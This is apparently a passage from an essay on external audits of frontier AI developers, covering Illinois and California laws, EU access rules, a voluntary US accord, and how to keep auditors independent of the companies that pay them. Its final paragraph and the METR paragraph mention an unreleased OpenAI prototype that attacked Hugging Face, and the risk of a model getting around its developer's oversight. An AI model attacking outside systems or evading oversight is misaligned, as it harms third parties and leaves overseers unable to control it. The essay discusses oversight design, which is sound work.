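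The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with its published safety framework. This requires internal records but not necessarily the weights. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, developers publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* is worded differently and could mean that the officials also get only the redacted summary. If so, the officials would know little more than the public about what the developer had removed.

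Two California bills introduced in 2025 focus on auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would set out what it would inspect in its own plan. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have forced a developer to admit an auditor or publish an audit.

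Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Evaluators can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Commission must protect trade secrets, and the Act doesn't require it to publish the findings.

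Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must use the data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Bekavac and Mayer point out that Article 40 doesn't mention source code but doesn't exclude it.

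Recent national commitments in the United States are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord under which the companies will police themselves, according to the Associated Press. The accord provides for an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court, so what the auditor sees and publishes will depend on each company.

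Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could watch the companies make decisions, which even a level 2 auditor mostly can't do. But this access isn't much use unless evaluators have the right to attend the relevant meetings and report what happened there.

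### Keeping reviewers independent

Hibbard objects to confidential auditors altogether. In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), he writes that control of humanity is too important to entrust to any small group, and that industries have often captured their regulators. He would deny internet access to any AI system that communicates with the public unless its makers publish its source code, design, training procedures and instructions. He argues that auditors would have to analyse all that information anyway, and that doing so in public would keep them thorough and honest.

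His list doesn't include the trained weights or the training data, so it wouldn't reveal the penalty on Ann's address, which a confidential auditor with the loan records could find. But he has a good point about small groups. Brundage and colleagues propose an official body to audit the auditors and, at level 4, several teams that don't depend on one another. An auditor is less likely to bury a finding if another team may discover it. There are few experts, though, and many hold shares in the companies. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test developers' models.

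Payment is another problem, because an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues mention rules in other fields that treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor who worked only for six leading AI companies, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each company, which is above both limits.

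The companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

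METR takes no payment for work like the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It still needed OpenAI's goodwill. The researchers write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access like the European Commission's would remove much of this pressure. Where access depends on a contract, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses a request without good reason, to deter such refusals.

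Confidentiality keeps test questions out of developers' training data, and it protects trade secrets and information that could help attackers. But the company usually decides what to remove from a report, and it can use that power to hide embarrassing findings. METR's statement about redactions is an easy but partial remedy. Giving a regulator the full report is better, because someone with no stake in the company's reputation can then compare it with the redacted version.

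The Illinois law is open to a different criticism, that its audits check procedures and not behaviour. Auditors assess each developer against a safety framework that the developer wrote, so a company can make its audit easier to pass by promising less. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill, which could mean that the audits are sensible or that they are easy to pass. The mortgage bank might have passed such an audit, since it had deliberately kept race out of its model. An auditor can partly fix this by rerunning some of the company's own tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend at level 2.

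But procedures matter too, especially for models that the public never uses. The Illinois law requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was a model the public never used, and before July only people with access to OpenAI's internal work could have questioned its precautions.
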